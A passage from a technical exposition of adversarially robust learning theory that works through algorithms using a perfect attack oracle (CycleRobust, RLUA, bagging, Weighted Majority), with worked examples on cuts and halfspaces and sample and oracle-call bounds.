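3. If the oracle certifies ĥ on the example, change nothing. If it returns a perturbation z that ĥ mislabels, give the pair (z, yᵢ) to the online learner and let ĥ be the updated predictor. Either way, move on to the next example.
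4. If the pass included at least one such correction, begin another pass. Otherwise, stop and output ĥ.

The algorithm has to make repeated passes because a certificate applies only to the predictor that the oracle examined. Correcting the predictor on the tenth example may change its prediction at some point in U(x₃), and the new predictor may still be wrong elsewhere in U(x₁₀).

### Finding a hidden cut at 700

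In the example with 1,024 points, suppose the hidden cut is 700. Cut 1,024 mislabels the clean point 1,024, so the learner can drop that cut at the start, which leaves 1,023 candidates. Suppose also that the online learner uses halving. It labels each point as most of the remaining candidates do, and after a mistake it discards every candidate that mislabels the same point. The majority vote of a run of neighbouring cuts is the middle cut, so the first submission is cut 512.

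Suppose the sample is (1, +) and (1,024, −), and the oracle always returns the mislabelled point closest to the submitted cut. These answers rule out as few candidates as possible.

| Pass | Submitted with (1, +) | Answer | Submitted with (1,024, −) | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cut 512 | point 513 | cut 768 | point 768 | 513 to 767 |
| 2 | cut 640 | point 641 | cut 704 | point 704 | 641 to 703 |
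| 3 | cut 672 | point 673 | cut 688 | certificate | 673 to 703 |
| 4 | cut 688 | point 689 | cut 696 | certificate | 689 to 703 |
| 5 | cut 696 | point 697 | cut 700 | certificate | 697 to 703 |
| 6 | cut 700 | certificate | cut 700 | certificate | 697 to 703 |

The run takes twelve oracle calls, seven of which lead to corrections. The online learner still has seven candidates at the end, and the search stops only because the oracle certifies cut 700 on both examples.

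Each correction removes at least half of the candidates, so their number falls from 1,023 to at most 511, then 255, and so on, down to 1 after nine corrections. The learner never needs more than nine corrections for any hidden cut, and with this oracle it needs all nine when the cut is 701. A more helpful oracle would return point 700 and then point 701, and the learner would finish after two corrections. The oracle may not choose such helpful points, so the guarantee has to hold for the least helpful answers.

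### Why the loop ends

Suppose the Littlestone dimension k = lit(H) is finite. Montasser and colleagues prove that in the realizable setting, CycleRobust needs O((k + log(1/δ))/ε) examples and about k oracle calls per example, for any perturbation set U.

The bound on calls follows from the mistake bound for online learning. In the realizable setting, some member of H agrees with every pair (z, yᵢ) that the oracle's answers produce, and the online learner has mislabelled every one of these points. The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most k mistakes on such a sequence, so there are at most k corrections. Every pass except the last contains at least one correction, so there are at most k + 1 passes and m(k + 1) calls. The paper counts k passes, leaving out the last one, which has no corrections. The bound does not depend on the size of U(x), which may be infinite. For cuts, every algorithm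 needs a number of calls that grows with k.

The predictor does not change during the last pass, so the oracle certifies the same ĥ as robust on all m examples. A robust empirical risk minimizer would also make no robust errors on the sample, but it has to return a member of H, while CycleRobust does not have to.

The 2019 class that defeats every proper learner shows why it matters that CycleRobust can submit predictors outside H. Each predictor in the class has its own weak images, and a single − label identifies the predictor, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. The Standard Optimal Algorithm begins by labelling every input +, which no member of H does. If all the clean images are +, the oracle certifies this predictor on every example and the run ends after one pass. A version of CycleRobust that submitted only members of H could end with a predictor that is robust on the sample but has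 weak images elsewhere. Montasser and colleagues remark that for CycleRobust the oracle only has to accept predictors from H. That is true if the online learner is proper, but the Standard Optimal Algorithm is often improper.

### Rebuilding the predictor from the corrected examples

The proof then uses a form of sample compression to show that ĥ is robust on new examples. The compression set consists of the training examples that led to at least one correction, in their original order. These are the clean examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), not the perturbations, and there are at most k of them.

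Running CycleRobust on the compression set alone reproduces ĥ. Both runs start from the same predictor, and the new run skips only examples on which the oracle certified every predictor the learner submitted. At the first example that led to a correction, the learner submits the same predictor as before, receives the same perturbation and makes the same update. The same holds for every later correction, so both runs end with ĥ.

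This step requires the oracle to be deterministic. If the oracle answered cut 512 with point 513 in one run and point 700 in another, the two runs could end with different predictors. The bound on the number of corrections holds for any sequence of valid answers, so it does not require determinism. The answers can also be random if they are fixed for every possible query before the sample is drawn, because the proof then applies to each fixed set of answers separately.

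The same step requires a conservative online learner, one that changes only after a mistake. Otherwise a certified example could affect the learner, and leaving it out could change the result. CycleRobust already withholds certified examples from the learner, so the assumption mainly rules out variants, such as one that also trains the learner on each clean example. That variant could update the predictor on examples outside the compression set, and a run on that set would miss those updates.

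The compression scheme is also stable, because if we delete any examples outside the compression set, the algorithm makes the same corrections and ends with the same compression set. In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved a bound for stable schemes that avoids the factor log m in the usual compression bound. They used it to show that support vector machines learn halfspaces at the optimal rate, which settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had posed in 1974. Montasser and colleagues extended the proof of the bound from ordinary errors to robust errors.

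Suppose first that m is a multiple of 2k, and divide the sample into 2k equal blocks. The compression set has at most k examples, so some k blocks contain all of it. By stability, CycleRobust would produce the same ĥ from those k blocks alone. ĥ makes no robust errors on the other k blocks, which hold m/2 examples.

Now fix a choice of k blocks before looking at the data. The predictor trained on them does not depend on the other m/2 examples, which therefore serve as a fresh test. If the predictor's robust risk is above ε, it passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m/2), which is at most e^(−εm/2). The number of ways to choose k blocks out of 2k is less than 4^k, so

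Pr[ R_U(ĥ; D) > ε ] ≤ 4^k · e^(−εm/2)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives (2/m)(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)). If m is not a multiple of 2k, the blocks differ slightly in size, but any k of them still hold at least (m − 2k)/2 examples. So for every m > 2k, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_U(ĥ; D) ≤ (2 / (m − 2k)) · (k ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

The proof depends only on whether a predictor passes or fails on each fresh example, so it also works for robust errors, where passing means labelling all of U(x) correctly instead of just one input.

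### What the bound costs in numbers

The class of all 1,024 cuts has k = 10. For ε = δ = 0.05, k ln 4 is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) about 3.00, so

m = 20 + (2/0.05) · 16.86 ≈ 694.4

and 695 examples are enough. Each costs at most 11 calls, or 7,645 calls in all. The usual compression argument counts m^k choices of examples where this proof counts fewer than 4^k choices of blocks, and it would require about 1,500 examples. Both figures cover every distribution for which some cut has zero robust risk. In the two-point example, CycleRobust finds the hidden cut as soon as the sample contains both points.

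An earlier algorithm, from the 2020 paper *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, also combines an online learner with a perfect attack oracle, which the paper calls a mistake oracle. It needs on the order of k·log(k/δ)/ε examples and the same order of oracle calls. CycleRobust needs fewer examples by a factor of log k, but its bound on calls grows with k² instead of k log k. In 2026, Montasser used CycleRobust as the minimizer inside larger algorithms to obtain a better bound on calls for learners that need fewer examples.

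This argument requires a finite k. If cuts can be at any real number between 0 and 1, halving can go on forever, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The certificates must also be correct. If the oracle could overlook a perturbation, the loop might stop too early, so learning from imperfect attackers requires a weaker goal.

### Several kinds of attack at once

Engineers often want one predictor to withstand several kinds of attack, such as small pixel changes, rotations and stickers. Montasser and colleagues point out that engineers can build a perfect oracle for each kind and combine them. The combined oracle passes the predictor and the example to each oracle in turn. It returns the first perturbation found, and issues a certificate only if every oracle does. If the component oracles are deterministic and called in a fixed order, the combined oracle is also deterministic, and the proof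 applies to the union of the perturbation sets.

The number of examples stays the same, because the bound on corrections doesn't depend on U. With three oracles, the earlier figure of 695 examples is unchanged, and the number of calls to individual oracles rises to at most 22,935. Realizability is harder to satisfy, because one predictor in H must now withstand all the attacks together. Suppose one attack can move point 1 as far as point 700, and another can move point 1,024 down to point 601. For each attack alone, some cut is robust, but together the attacks can turn both clean points into point 650, and no predictor can give it both labels.

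### Halfspaces and the ellipsoid method

Halfspaces on real-valued data have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the CycleRobust theorem does not cover them. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) uses geometry in place of CycleRobust's online learner.

A halfspace in n dimensions labels an input x with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of x with a weight vector w. A weight vector makes no robust errors on the sample if y⟨w, z⟩ > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x). Each condition restricts w to one side of a hyperplane, so the set of solutions is convex even when the sets U(x) are not.

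When the oracle returns a perturbation z that w mislabels, z also narrows down where the solutions lie, because y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0 but every solution v satisfies y⟨v, z⟩ > 0. In two dimensions, let w = (1, 0), and suppose the oracle returns z = (−1, 2) for a positive example. Then ⟨w, z⟩ = −1, and every solution (v₁, v₂) must satisfy 2v₂ > v₁, which rules out half of the plane.

The ellipsoid method is a standard algorithm for finding a point in a convex set from such cuts. It maintains an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its centre. If the centre is not a solution, it takes the half of the ellipsoid that must contain the solutions, encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeats. It finds a solution after O(n²b) tests, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions, examples and perturbations. Each test takes up to m calls to the attack oracle, one for each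 training example.

Montasser and colleagues also asked when an attack oracle for halfspaces can run efficiently. An efficient separation oracle for U is sufficient. This procedure either confirms that a point lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating the point from U(x). An approximate separation oracle is also necessary, because any efficient way of computing the robust error of halfspaces yields one. Norm balls meet this condition, as do rotations and translations of images, given a separation oracle for them.

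The running time depends on b, and the 2020 paper notes that ordinary halfspace learning had the same limitation. Removing it there required a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the length of the numbers. Finding such an algorithm was an open problem when the paper appeared. It does not by itself remove b from the robust problem, where there may be infinitely many constraints and the learner discovers them one attack at a time.

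### Asking about a whole neighbourhood or a single point

Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell studied an oracle closely related to the perfect attack oracle in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022). Under their definition of robustness, the predictor must agree with a target c in H at every point within distance ρ of x, and c may change its label inside that ball. The learner knows the ball but not the labels inside it, whereas in the model of Montasser and colleagues it knows the correct label of every perturbation but not which inputs are perturbations.

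In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a predictor h and a training input x. The oracle either confirms that h and c agree everywhere within distance λ of x, or returns a point where they differ. If λ = ρ, the learner can use the Standard Optimal Algorithm much as CycleRobust does, with about lit(H) queries per example.

If λ is slightly smaller than ρ, the oracle may be useless. Suppose the inputs are bit strings and the attacker can flip up to ρ = 3 bits. One possible target labels a string + exactly when its first three bits are 1, and another does so exactly when its first four bits are 1. Every clean example is the all-zeros string. Both targets label everything within two flips of it −, so no query of radius λ = 2 can distinguish them. But the targets disagree on the string the attacker gets by setting the first three bits to 1. If we choose the target by a coin toss, every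 learner has an expected robust risk of at least 1/2.

These targets are conjunctions, which label a string + if certain bits have certain values. When λ = ρ, Gourdeau and colleagues learn conjunctions with far fewer queries than repeated passes would need. Their algorithm starts with all 2n possible conditions on n bits, which no string can satisfy together, and removes those that a + example violates. It never removes a condition that belongs to the target, so it can only err by labelling a + point as −. Each such error leads it to remove at least one more condition. Every change brings the predictor closer to the target, so an example that has passed once will always pass. The algorithm therefore needs at most m + 2n queries for m examples. For n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, it needs 500 examples and at most 540 queries.

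For halfspaces, limiting the attacker's precision makes the number of queries finite. The attacker may return z only if h and c are each constant on the ball of radius τ around z and disagree there. For cuts between 0 and 1 and τ = 1/1,024, the corresponding Littlestone dimension is 9. The Perceptron, a classic online learner for halfspaces, makes at most B²/τ² mistakes if all inputs lie within distance B of the origin. With B = 1 and the same τ, this bound is 1,048,576. Each additional bit of precision multiplies it by four, while the bound for the ellipsoid method grows only linearly with the number of bits.

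A local membership query gives the learner only the label of a single point near a training example. In the model of Montasser and colleagues, this would add no information, since every perturbation has the label of its clean input. It does add information in the model of Gourdeau and colleagues, but they prove that for conjunctions and uniformly random strings, 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) membership queries are not enough, whatever the query radius. For ρ = 20, that is over a million examples and half a million queries. In the proof, the target imposes 2ρ conditions, so almost every string is labelled −, and each − answer rules out only a tiny share of the possible targets. With probability at least 1/4, the learner sees only − labels and has to guess between two conjunctions that differ near almost half of all inputs.

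According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, equivalence queries are more powerful than membership queries for an even simpler class, in which each target labels exactly one string + and all others −. With an equivalence query, the learner can submit the predictor that labels everything −, and if the + string lies in the ball, the oracle must return it. With membership queries, the learner has to try strings one at a time, and for 80 bits and 20 flips the ball contains more than 10^18 of them. The two kinds of query are equally powerful for parities, which label a string by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. The learner can flip one bit at a time and see which flips change the label, so for n-bit strings, n membership queries reveal the whole target.

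## Can the number of examples be made independent of the Littlestone dimension?

Suppose the row of points in the cut example has 2^1000 positions instead of 1,024, so that each position is a number with 1,000 binary digits. The VC dimension and dual VC dimension of the cuts are still 1, but their Littlestone dimension is now 1,000. The number of examples that the theorem requires for CycleRobust grows with the Littlestone dimension, rising from 695 to 57,572 for ε = δ = 0.05.

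Cuts need far fewer examples than that. Suppose a learner returns a cut that makes no robust errors on its sample and lies to the right of the hidden cut. The returned cut makes robust errors only on − examples, and it gets more of them wrong the further right it lies. If its robust risk is above ε, it gets wrong every example that the nearest cut on that side with risk above ε gets wrong. A sample of m random examples contains none of these with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The same holds on the left, so the learner fails with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m, which is below 0.05 for m = 72, however long the row is. CycleRobust with halving returns a cut with no robust errors on its sample, so 72 examples are enough for it. The compression proof gives a larger number because its bound depends on the number of corrections, which may be 1,000.

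In a general class, errors are not nested in this way, and a predictor that makes no robust errors on the sample can still do badly on new examples, as the 300 images showed. A 2019 algorithm avoids the Littlestone dimension when the learner knows U, using about d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a learner with only a perfect attack oracle can do something similar. They answered with RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), which follows the 2019 algorithm. That algorithm uses U to run RERM on small groups of examples and to list the perturbations of the training examples. RLUA has to do both through the oracle.

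### An online learner with simple predictors

CycleRobust can replace RERM because the predictor it outputs makes no robust errors on the input examples. RLUA therefore runs CycleRobust on every subset of n training examples and stores the resulting predictors.

The size n must be a constant times the VC dimension of the predictors the online learner can produce, so that a predictor that fits n random points is probably right on most others. This rules out the Standard Optimal Algorithm as the online learner, at least for a general proof. Its predictors may lie outside H, and when RLUA appeared nobody knew whether their VC dimension was bounded in terms of the Littlestone dimension of H.

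Hanneke, Livni and Moran had just found a substitute, an online learner that makes O(lit(H)) mistakes while using only majority votes of O(d*) members of H. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* proves that such a learner exists by treating the choice of a predictor as a game between the learner and an opponent, and extending von Neumann's minimax theorem to games with infinitely many moves. The extension fails only for games whose payoff table contains arbitrarily large copies of the cut pattern. A class with finite Littlestone dimension has finite threshold dimension, so it does not contain arbitrarily large copies.

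Let v and v* be the VC dimension and dual VC dimension of these votes. Standard results on combining predictors give

v = O( d·d*·log d* ) and v* = O( d*·log d* )

Neither quantity involves lit(H), which now affects only how long each run of CycleRobust takes.

### Making the oracle reveal one perturbation for each pattern

The boosting step requires a list of perturbations of the training examples, but the learner cannot see U(x), which may be infinite. As in the 2019 algorithm, the list needs only one perturbation for each pattern of right and wrong labels from the stored predictors.

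For a training example (x, y), the learner keeps a set P of the perturbations found so far, starting with x itself. It then builds a predictor f_P, which it uses only to query the oracle. The pattern of an input is the set of stored predictors that label it y. f_P outputs y on an input if some point in P has the same pattern, and the opposite label otherwise. The oracle can therefore return only a perturbation whose pattern is missing from P. The learner adds this perturbation to P and queries again, until the oracle certifies f_P. At that point P contains a representative of every pattern in U(x).

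For example, in the row of 1,024 points with the hidden cut at 700, suppose the sample contains two copies of (1, +) and two of (1,024, −). RLUA runs CycleRobust on every pair, with halving as the online learner and the same unhelpful oracle as before. The pair of (1, +) copies gives cut 768, the pair of (1,024, −) copies gives cut 512, and every mixed pair gives cut 700, so RLUA stores three different predictors.

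For (1, +), the learner starts with point 1, which all three cuts label +. The predictor f_P labels a point + only if all three cuts do, which holds for points 1 to 512. The oracle must return a point between 513 and 700, where cut 512 is wrong and the other two are right. With this pattern added, f_P labels points 1 to 700 +, and the oracle certifies it. For (1,024, −), the oracle likewise returns one point between 701 and 768, where only cut 768 is wrong. After four calls the learner has four points, and any vote among the three cuts that is right at these four is right at all 1,024 perturbations.

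In general there may be many more patterns. Sauer's lemma, applied with the roles of points and predictors swapped, bounds the number of patterns by the number of stored predictors raised to the power v*. Since there are at most (em/n)^n subsets of size n, Montasser and colleagues get at most m^(n·v*) patterns for each training example.

### From the revealed points to a vote

Boosting now runs on the list of revealed points much as it did in 2019, with no further oracle calls. To find the next voter, the learner draws n points according to the current weights, replaces each with the clean training example it came from, and looks up the predictor that CycleRobust returned for those examples. This predictor makes no robust errors on the examples, so it labels all the drawn points correctly. With constant probability, its weighted error on the whole list is below 1/3.

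By the end, the majority vote is correct at every revealed point, and therefore at every perturbation of every training example. The learner then randomly selects O(v*) members of the vote, repeating the selection until their majority is also correct at all of these perturbations.

The learner replaces perturbations with clean examples because of the compression argument that follows. Each voter is the output of CycleRobust on at most n clean examples, so O(v·v*) training examples are enough to rebuild the whole vote, and the rest of the sample can serve as a fresh test. A vote rebuilt from perturbations would not allow this. Which perturbations the oracle reveals depends on the stored predictors, and these depend on the entire sample, so nothing would be left over as a fresh test. With the clean examples, the robust risk is at most

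O( v·v*·log(m)/m + log(1/δ)/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The product v·v* is O(d·d*²·log² d*). The bound on the number of examples has one more factor of d* than in 2019 (apart from logarithms), because the voters are now themselves votes among members of H.

### Where the exponential number of calls comes from

RLUA makes about m^n·lit(H) calls to run CycleRobust on every subset, and up to m^(n·v*+1) calls to reveal the patterns. A set of 1,000 examples has 2.6 × 10^23 subsets of size ten. If the stored predictors have dual VC dimension 3, Sauer's lemma allows about 3 × 10^69 patterns for each training example.

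In this form, the bound on oracle calls also grows quickly as ε shrinks. Halving ε roughly doubles m, which multiplies the bound by 2^(n·v*+1). Montasser and colleagues avoid this by using RLUA only as a weak learner. They fix its target at robust risk 1/3 with failure probability 1/3, for which m₀ = O(d·d*²·log² d*) examples are enough, and add an outer boosting loop. The loop weights the clean training examples and lowers the weight of those on which the latest predictor is robustly correct. Identifying these takes one oracle call per example. After O(log m) rounds, the majority vote of the predictors has no robust errors on the sample.

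The large powers now have m₀ as their base instead of m. Since d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, the logarithm of m₀ is O(d), and a power of m₀ with exponent n·v* is at most 2 to the power O(d²·d*²·log² d*). The paper's second theorem then states that for any perturbation set, the number of examples needed is

m = O( (q/ε)·log²(q/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ) ), where q = d·d*²·log² d*

and the number of oracle calls is at most

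( 2^O(d²·d*²·log² d*) · lit(H) + m ) · log m · log( log(m)/δ )

up to a constant factor. For the cuts, d and d* stay at 1 however long the row is, so the exponential is a constant and the calls grow only in proportion to lit(H). For richer classes the number is out of reach. With d = d* = 10, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the exponential factor is 2^10,000, which has 3,011 digits. Montasser and colleagues named as a goal a bound of the form poly(d, d*)·lit(H), where "poly" stands for some polynomial, "or more ambitiously" poly(d)·lit(H).

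### Bagging CycleRobust

The August 2026 bagging theorem, on majority votes among minimizers run on bootstrap samples, achieves the first of these goals. Montasser states that with an attack oracle the theorem reduces the number of calls to poly(d, d*)·lit(H), but he does not write out the polynomial. The two papers together are enough to derive one.

The derivation first replaces RERM with CycleRobust. The bagging proof requires the minimizer to make no robust errors on its bootstrap sample and to be a fixed function of that sample. It also requires the outputs to come from a class with finite VC dimension and dual VC dimension, but this class doesn't have to be H. CycleRobust meets these conditions if its online learner is the one with simple predictors and the oracle always answers the same query in the same way. The output of CycleRobust can depend on the order of the examples, but the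 proof still holds because it averages over bootstrap samples in every order.

The bagging theorem then holds with v and v* in place of d and d*. The learner needs O((v + log(1/δ))/ε) examples and O(v* + log(1/δ)) runs. A run uses fewer than m examples and takes O(lit(H)) passes over them, with one call per example in each pass. Multiplying the number of runs, the size of a sample and the number of passes gives

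O( v* + log(1/δ) ) · O( (v + log(1/δ))/ε ) · O( lit(H) )

For constant δ, this is O(d·d*²·log² d*·lit(H)/ε) calls. With d = d* = 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor multiplying lit(H) is 1,000/ε, compared with 2^10,000 in the 2021 bound.

The learner keeps little of RLUA. It runs CycleRobust on a few random samples instead of on every subset. It does not weight perturbations, so it needs neither a list of them nor the queries that revealed the patterns. The learner can store the oracle's answers and reuse them when a query repeats. However, it must not start one run from the corrections found in another, even though this would save calls, because the resulting predictor would depend on examples outside its own bootstrap sample and the leave-one-out argument would fail.

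The same technique as in 2021 also removes the factor 1/ε from the lit(H) term in the number of calls. If the learner uses bagging only to reach robust risk 1/3 and adds an outer round of boosting, the bound becomes d·d*²·lit(H) + d·d*/ε calls, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of examples grows by a factor of about log² m.

CycleRobust could also be the minimizer in Hanneke and Shaeiri's binomial bagging, if the learner always puts the examples in a fixed order first. But the approximate version of binomial bagging runs the minimizer separately on about 3m/4 prefixes of the sample, so the number of calls would grow with m² instead of m.

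### Why the number of examples is not d/ε

When U is known, bagging needs d/ε examples. With an attack oracle instead, it needs v/ε, which is larger by a factor of d*·log d*. The extra factor arises because CycleRobust's predictors lie outside H. For some classes, a learner using an attack oracle cannot efficiently find a predictor inside H.

Suppose H has one predictor for each of a million points, and each predictor labels its own point − and everything else +. For this class d, d* and lit(H) are all 1. The only clean image is labelled +, and the attacker can turn it into any of the million points except one hidden point. The only predictor in H that makes no robust error is the one that labels the hidden point −, so RERM would have to return it. If the learner submits a predictor that labels several points −, the oracle returns one of them, and the learner may find out only that this point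 is not the hidden one. Finding the right predictor in H can therefore take 999,999 calls. CycleRobust with the Standard Optimal Algorithm instead submits the predictor that labels everything +, and the oracle certifies it at once.

"Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax in 0/1 ..." also characterizes the classes for which this problem does not arise, using the dual Helly number K. This is the smallest number such that, whenever no member of H fits a set of labelled points, at most K of those points are enough to rule out every member. For cuts, K is 2, since a set of labels that no cut fits either has a − somewhere before a + or contains a single label that every cut contradicts. For the class with a million points, K is a million, because no member labels all the points +, but if any one point is left out, some member fits the rest.

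*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* gives a proper online learner that makes at most 4·K·lit(H)·ln(2K) mistakes. With this learner, CycleRobust returns members of H, so it is a true robust minimizer on realizable samples. Bagging then needs only d/ε examples, for constant δ, and about d·d*·K·log(K)·lit(H)/ε calls. For cuts, only lit(H) and ε vary in this bound on calls.

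### The three methods side by side

The table compares the bounds for a general class in the realizable setting. The entries omit δ, constants and logarithms, including those in the exponent.

| Method | Examples | Oracle calls | Predictors the oracle must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleRobust (2021) | lit(H)/ε | lit(H)²/ε | Those of the online learner, which are members of H if it is proper |
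| RLUA with outer boosting (2021) | d·d*²/ε | 2^(d²·d*²)·lit(H) + d·d*²/ε | Votes among members of H, votes among such votes, and the specially built f_P |
| Bagging CycleRobust (2026) | d·d*/ε | d·d*²·lit(H)/ε | Votes among O(d*) members of H |

In 2021, a learner could use a smaller sample only by making an enormous number of calls. Bagging has better bounds than CycleRobust on both examples and calls once lit(H) is well above d·d*². If the row of 2^1000 points grows to 2^2000, the bound for CycleRobust goes from 57,572 to 115,024 examples and its number of calls roughly quadruples. For bagging, the number of examples stays the same and the number of calls doubles. CycleRobust is still the better choice for a class with a small Littlestone dimension and a very large dual VC dimension. If only calls matter, the 2020 algorithm is also better than bagging in many cases, since it makes about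 lit(H)·log(lit(H))/ε calls, though it needs equally many examples.

The last column matters for implementing the attack. Montasser and colleagues point out that RLUA must call the oracle on predictors well outside H, and ask how this could be done in practice. The predictor f_P is especially hard to attack. It evaluates every stored predictor to label one input, and its output switches labels wherever the pattern changes, so an attack such as PGD would have no useful gradient to follow. Bagging submits only the online learner's own votes. If H consists of neural networks, an attacker can average the scores of the networks in such a vote and follow the gradient of the average.

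### What remains of the dual VC dimension

The more ambitious goal, a bound of poly(d)·lit(H), is still open for general classes. The question matters only for learners whose number of examples does not depend on lit(H), because the 2020 algorithm already uses within a logarithmic factor of lit(H) calls for fixed ε and δ. For halfspaces d* equals d, and for some neural networks it is at most a polynomial in d, so for these classes the 2026 bound has the desired form whenever lit(H) is finite. But a class with d = 10 can have d* = 2,047, which makes d·d*² about 42 million.

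The dual dimension enters the bound in two places. The online learner needs votes of O(d*) members to keep its predictors simple, and bagging needs O(v*) runs to approximate the full vote at every input. Montasser's lower bound of d* runs applies to calls to RERM, not to an attack oracle, so it does not show that the second dependence is unavoidable here.

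## What if no predictor in the class is fully robust?

CycleRobust and every algorithm built on it require some predictor in H to be fully robust. One wrong label in the training data can break this assumption. Suppose the hidden cut is 700 and the sample has 1,000 examples, one of which is point 1 with the label −. Cut 700 is robustly correct on the other 999. When CycleRobust reaches the bad example, the oracle may return point 300, and the online learner then discards every cut from 300 onwards, including cut 700. On a correct copy of (1, +), the oracle may next return point 700, which rules out all the remaining cuts. Even if the online learner could continue, the loop would never end, because no predictor can give point 1 both labels and so every pass would include a correction.

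In the agnostic setting, the learner competes with R*, the smallest robust risk of any predictor in H, and must not discard a predictor because of a single error.

### Lowering weights instead of discarding predictors

Montasser and colleagues use a variant of Weighted Majority, an online algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth. Suppose first that H has a finite number N of predictors, called experts. Each starts with weight 1. For each training example, the learner submits the weighted majority vote to the attack oracle. If the oracle certifies the vote, the weights stay the same. If it returns a perturbation z, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that mislabels z by a fixed factor η below 1. The learner goes through the sample only once and calls the oracle once per example.

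Let M be the number of examples on which the oracle finds an error, and OPT the number on which the best expert makes a robust error. Whenever the vote mislabels z, experts with at least half of the total weight mislabel it too, so the total falls to at most (1 + η)/2 of its previous value. The best expert loses weight at most OPT times. Its final weight cannot exceed the total, so

η^OPT ≤ N · ((1 + η)/2)^M

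Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ ( OPT·ln(1/η) + ln N ) / ln( 2/(1 + η) )

Write γ for the step 1 − η. If γ is at most 1/2, then ln(1/η) ≤ γ + γ² and ln(2/(1 + η)) ≥ γ/2, so

M ≤ 2·OPT + 2γ·OPT + 2·ln N / γ

The last two terms are equal when γ = √(ln N / OPT), and the bound becomes

M ≤ 2·OPT + 4·√(OPT·ln N)

For the 1,024 cuts and OPT = 100, ln N is about 6.93, the step γ is about 0.26, and the bound is about 200 + 105 = 305 errors. The formula requires OPT to be at least 4·ln N, about 28 here, because γ would otherwise exceed 1/2. For smaller OPT, setting γ = 1/2 gives a bound of 3·OPT + 4·ln N.

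The 2021 paper gives a different step, the smaller of 2·ln N / T and 1/2, where T is the number of examples. This step doesn't yield the bound, because it makes the term 2·ln N / γ equal to T, and there can't be more than T errors anyway. The algorithm can also perform badly with this step. With 10,000 examples and 1,024 experts, of which 1,023 are wrong on every example and one is wrong on only 100, the step is about 0.0014. The bad experts then outvote the good one for about 5,000 rounds, and the vote makes about 5,100 errors instead of at most 305.

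The error is easy to repair. A learner does not know OPT in advance, but it can set γ = √(ln N / T) once T is at least 4·ln N. This gives a bound of 2·OPT + 4·√(T·ln N), which is enough for the paper's theorem about new examples.

### Simulated experts for infinite classes

If H is infinite, ln N is infinite too, so Montasser and colleagues replace the predictors with simulated experts, a technique that Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2009. Each expert runs its own copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm and predicts the opposite of the algorithm's output in a fixed list of at most lit(H) rounds. It then updates its version space as if its own prediction had been correct, so it never uses the true labels.

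For every h in H, one of these experts agrees with h on all the perturbations that the oracle returns. If h supplied the labels, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would make at most lit(H) mistakes, and the expert whose list consists of exactly those rounds corrects them all. The best expert therefore does at least as well as the best predictor in H. For lit(H) = 10 and 10,000 rounds there are about 2.7 × 10^33 lists, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, about 77. The result concerns the number of examples and oracle calls, not running time, because updating that many weights one by one is infeasible.

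Theorem 3 of the 2021 paper turns the mistake bound into a guarantee for new examples. The learner keeps the votes from all rounds and picks one at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the expected robust risk of its choice is at most 2R* + ε, provided that the number of examples is

m = O( ( lit(H)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε² )

With the 1,024 cuts as experts and ε = δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 102,000 examples, compared with 695 for CycleRobust in the realizable setting. The number is larger mainly because m now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

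The theorem's bound is O(m²) oracle calls because the proof reruns the algorithm from scratch on each prefix of the sample. But a single pass produces all the votes, so a learner that stores them needs only m calls.

The factor 2 is a more serious weakness. One of the two constant predictors has robust risk of at most 1/2, whatever U is, and the bound in Theorem 3 is no better than this once R* reaches 1/4.

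### Where the factor 2 comes from

A vote can be wrong when experts holding barely half of the weight are wrong, so the experts may average only half an error for each error of the vote. No deterministic online learner can avoid this factor of two. Suppose H contains only the two constant predictors, and an opponent always declares that the correct label is the one the learner did not predict. The learner is wrong in every round, but the better constant is wrong in at most half of them.

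*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) determines the best possible mistake bounds. If the best predictor in H makes k mistakes, a deterministic learner can make at most 2k + O(lit(H) + √(k·lit(H))), and a randomized learner can replace 2k with k. Neither bound depends on the number of rounds. With a suitable k, the paper's deterministic learner could replace Weighted Majority and remove the log(1/ε) factor from Theorem 3, though the factor of 2 would remain.

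Picking an expert at random does not solve the problem here, because the attacker sees which expert the learner picked. In the class with 300 images, each predictor has its own 100 weak images, so a random predictor has an average robust risk of 1/3, even though no perturbation fools more than one predictor. Randomization helps only if the attacker must choose the perturbation before the learner picks an expert.

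*Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) has the same factor of 2 in its bound, with a known U and at most k perturbations per input. Its learner calls an ordinary ERM about 32·ln(k)/ε² times. Between calls, it shifts weight within each example towards the perturbations that ERM's predictor got wrong. Feige, Mansour and Schapire had earlier analysed this algorithm and bounded the error of a randomly chosen predictor when the attacker moves first. Ahmadi and colleagues wanted a single vote over the predictors to be correct on all perturbations at once, and their bound is 2R* + ε.

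### Searching for the largest realizable subsample

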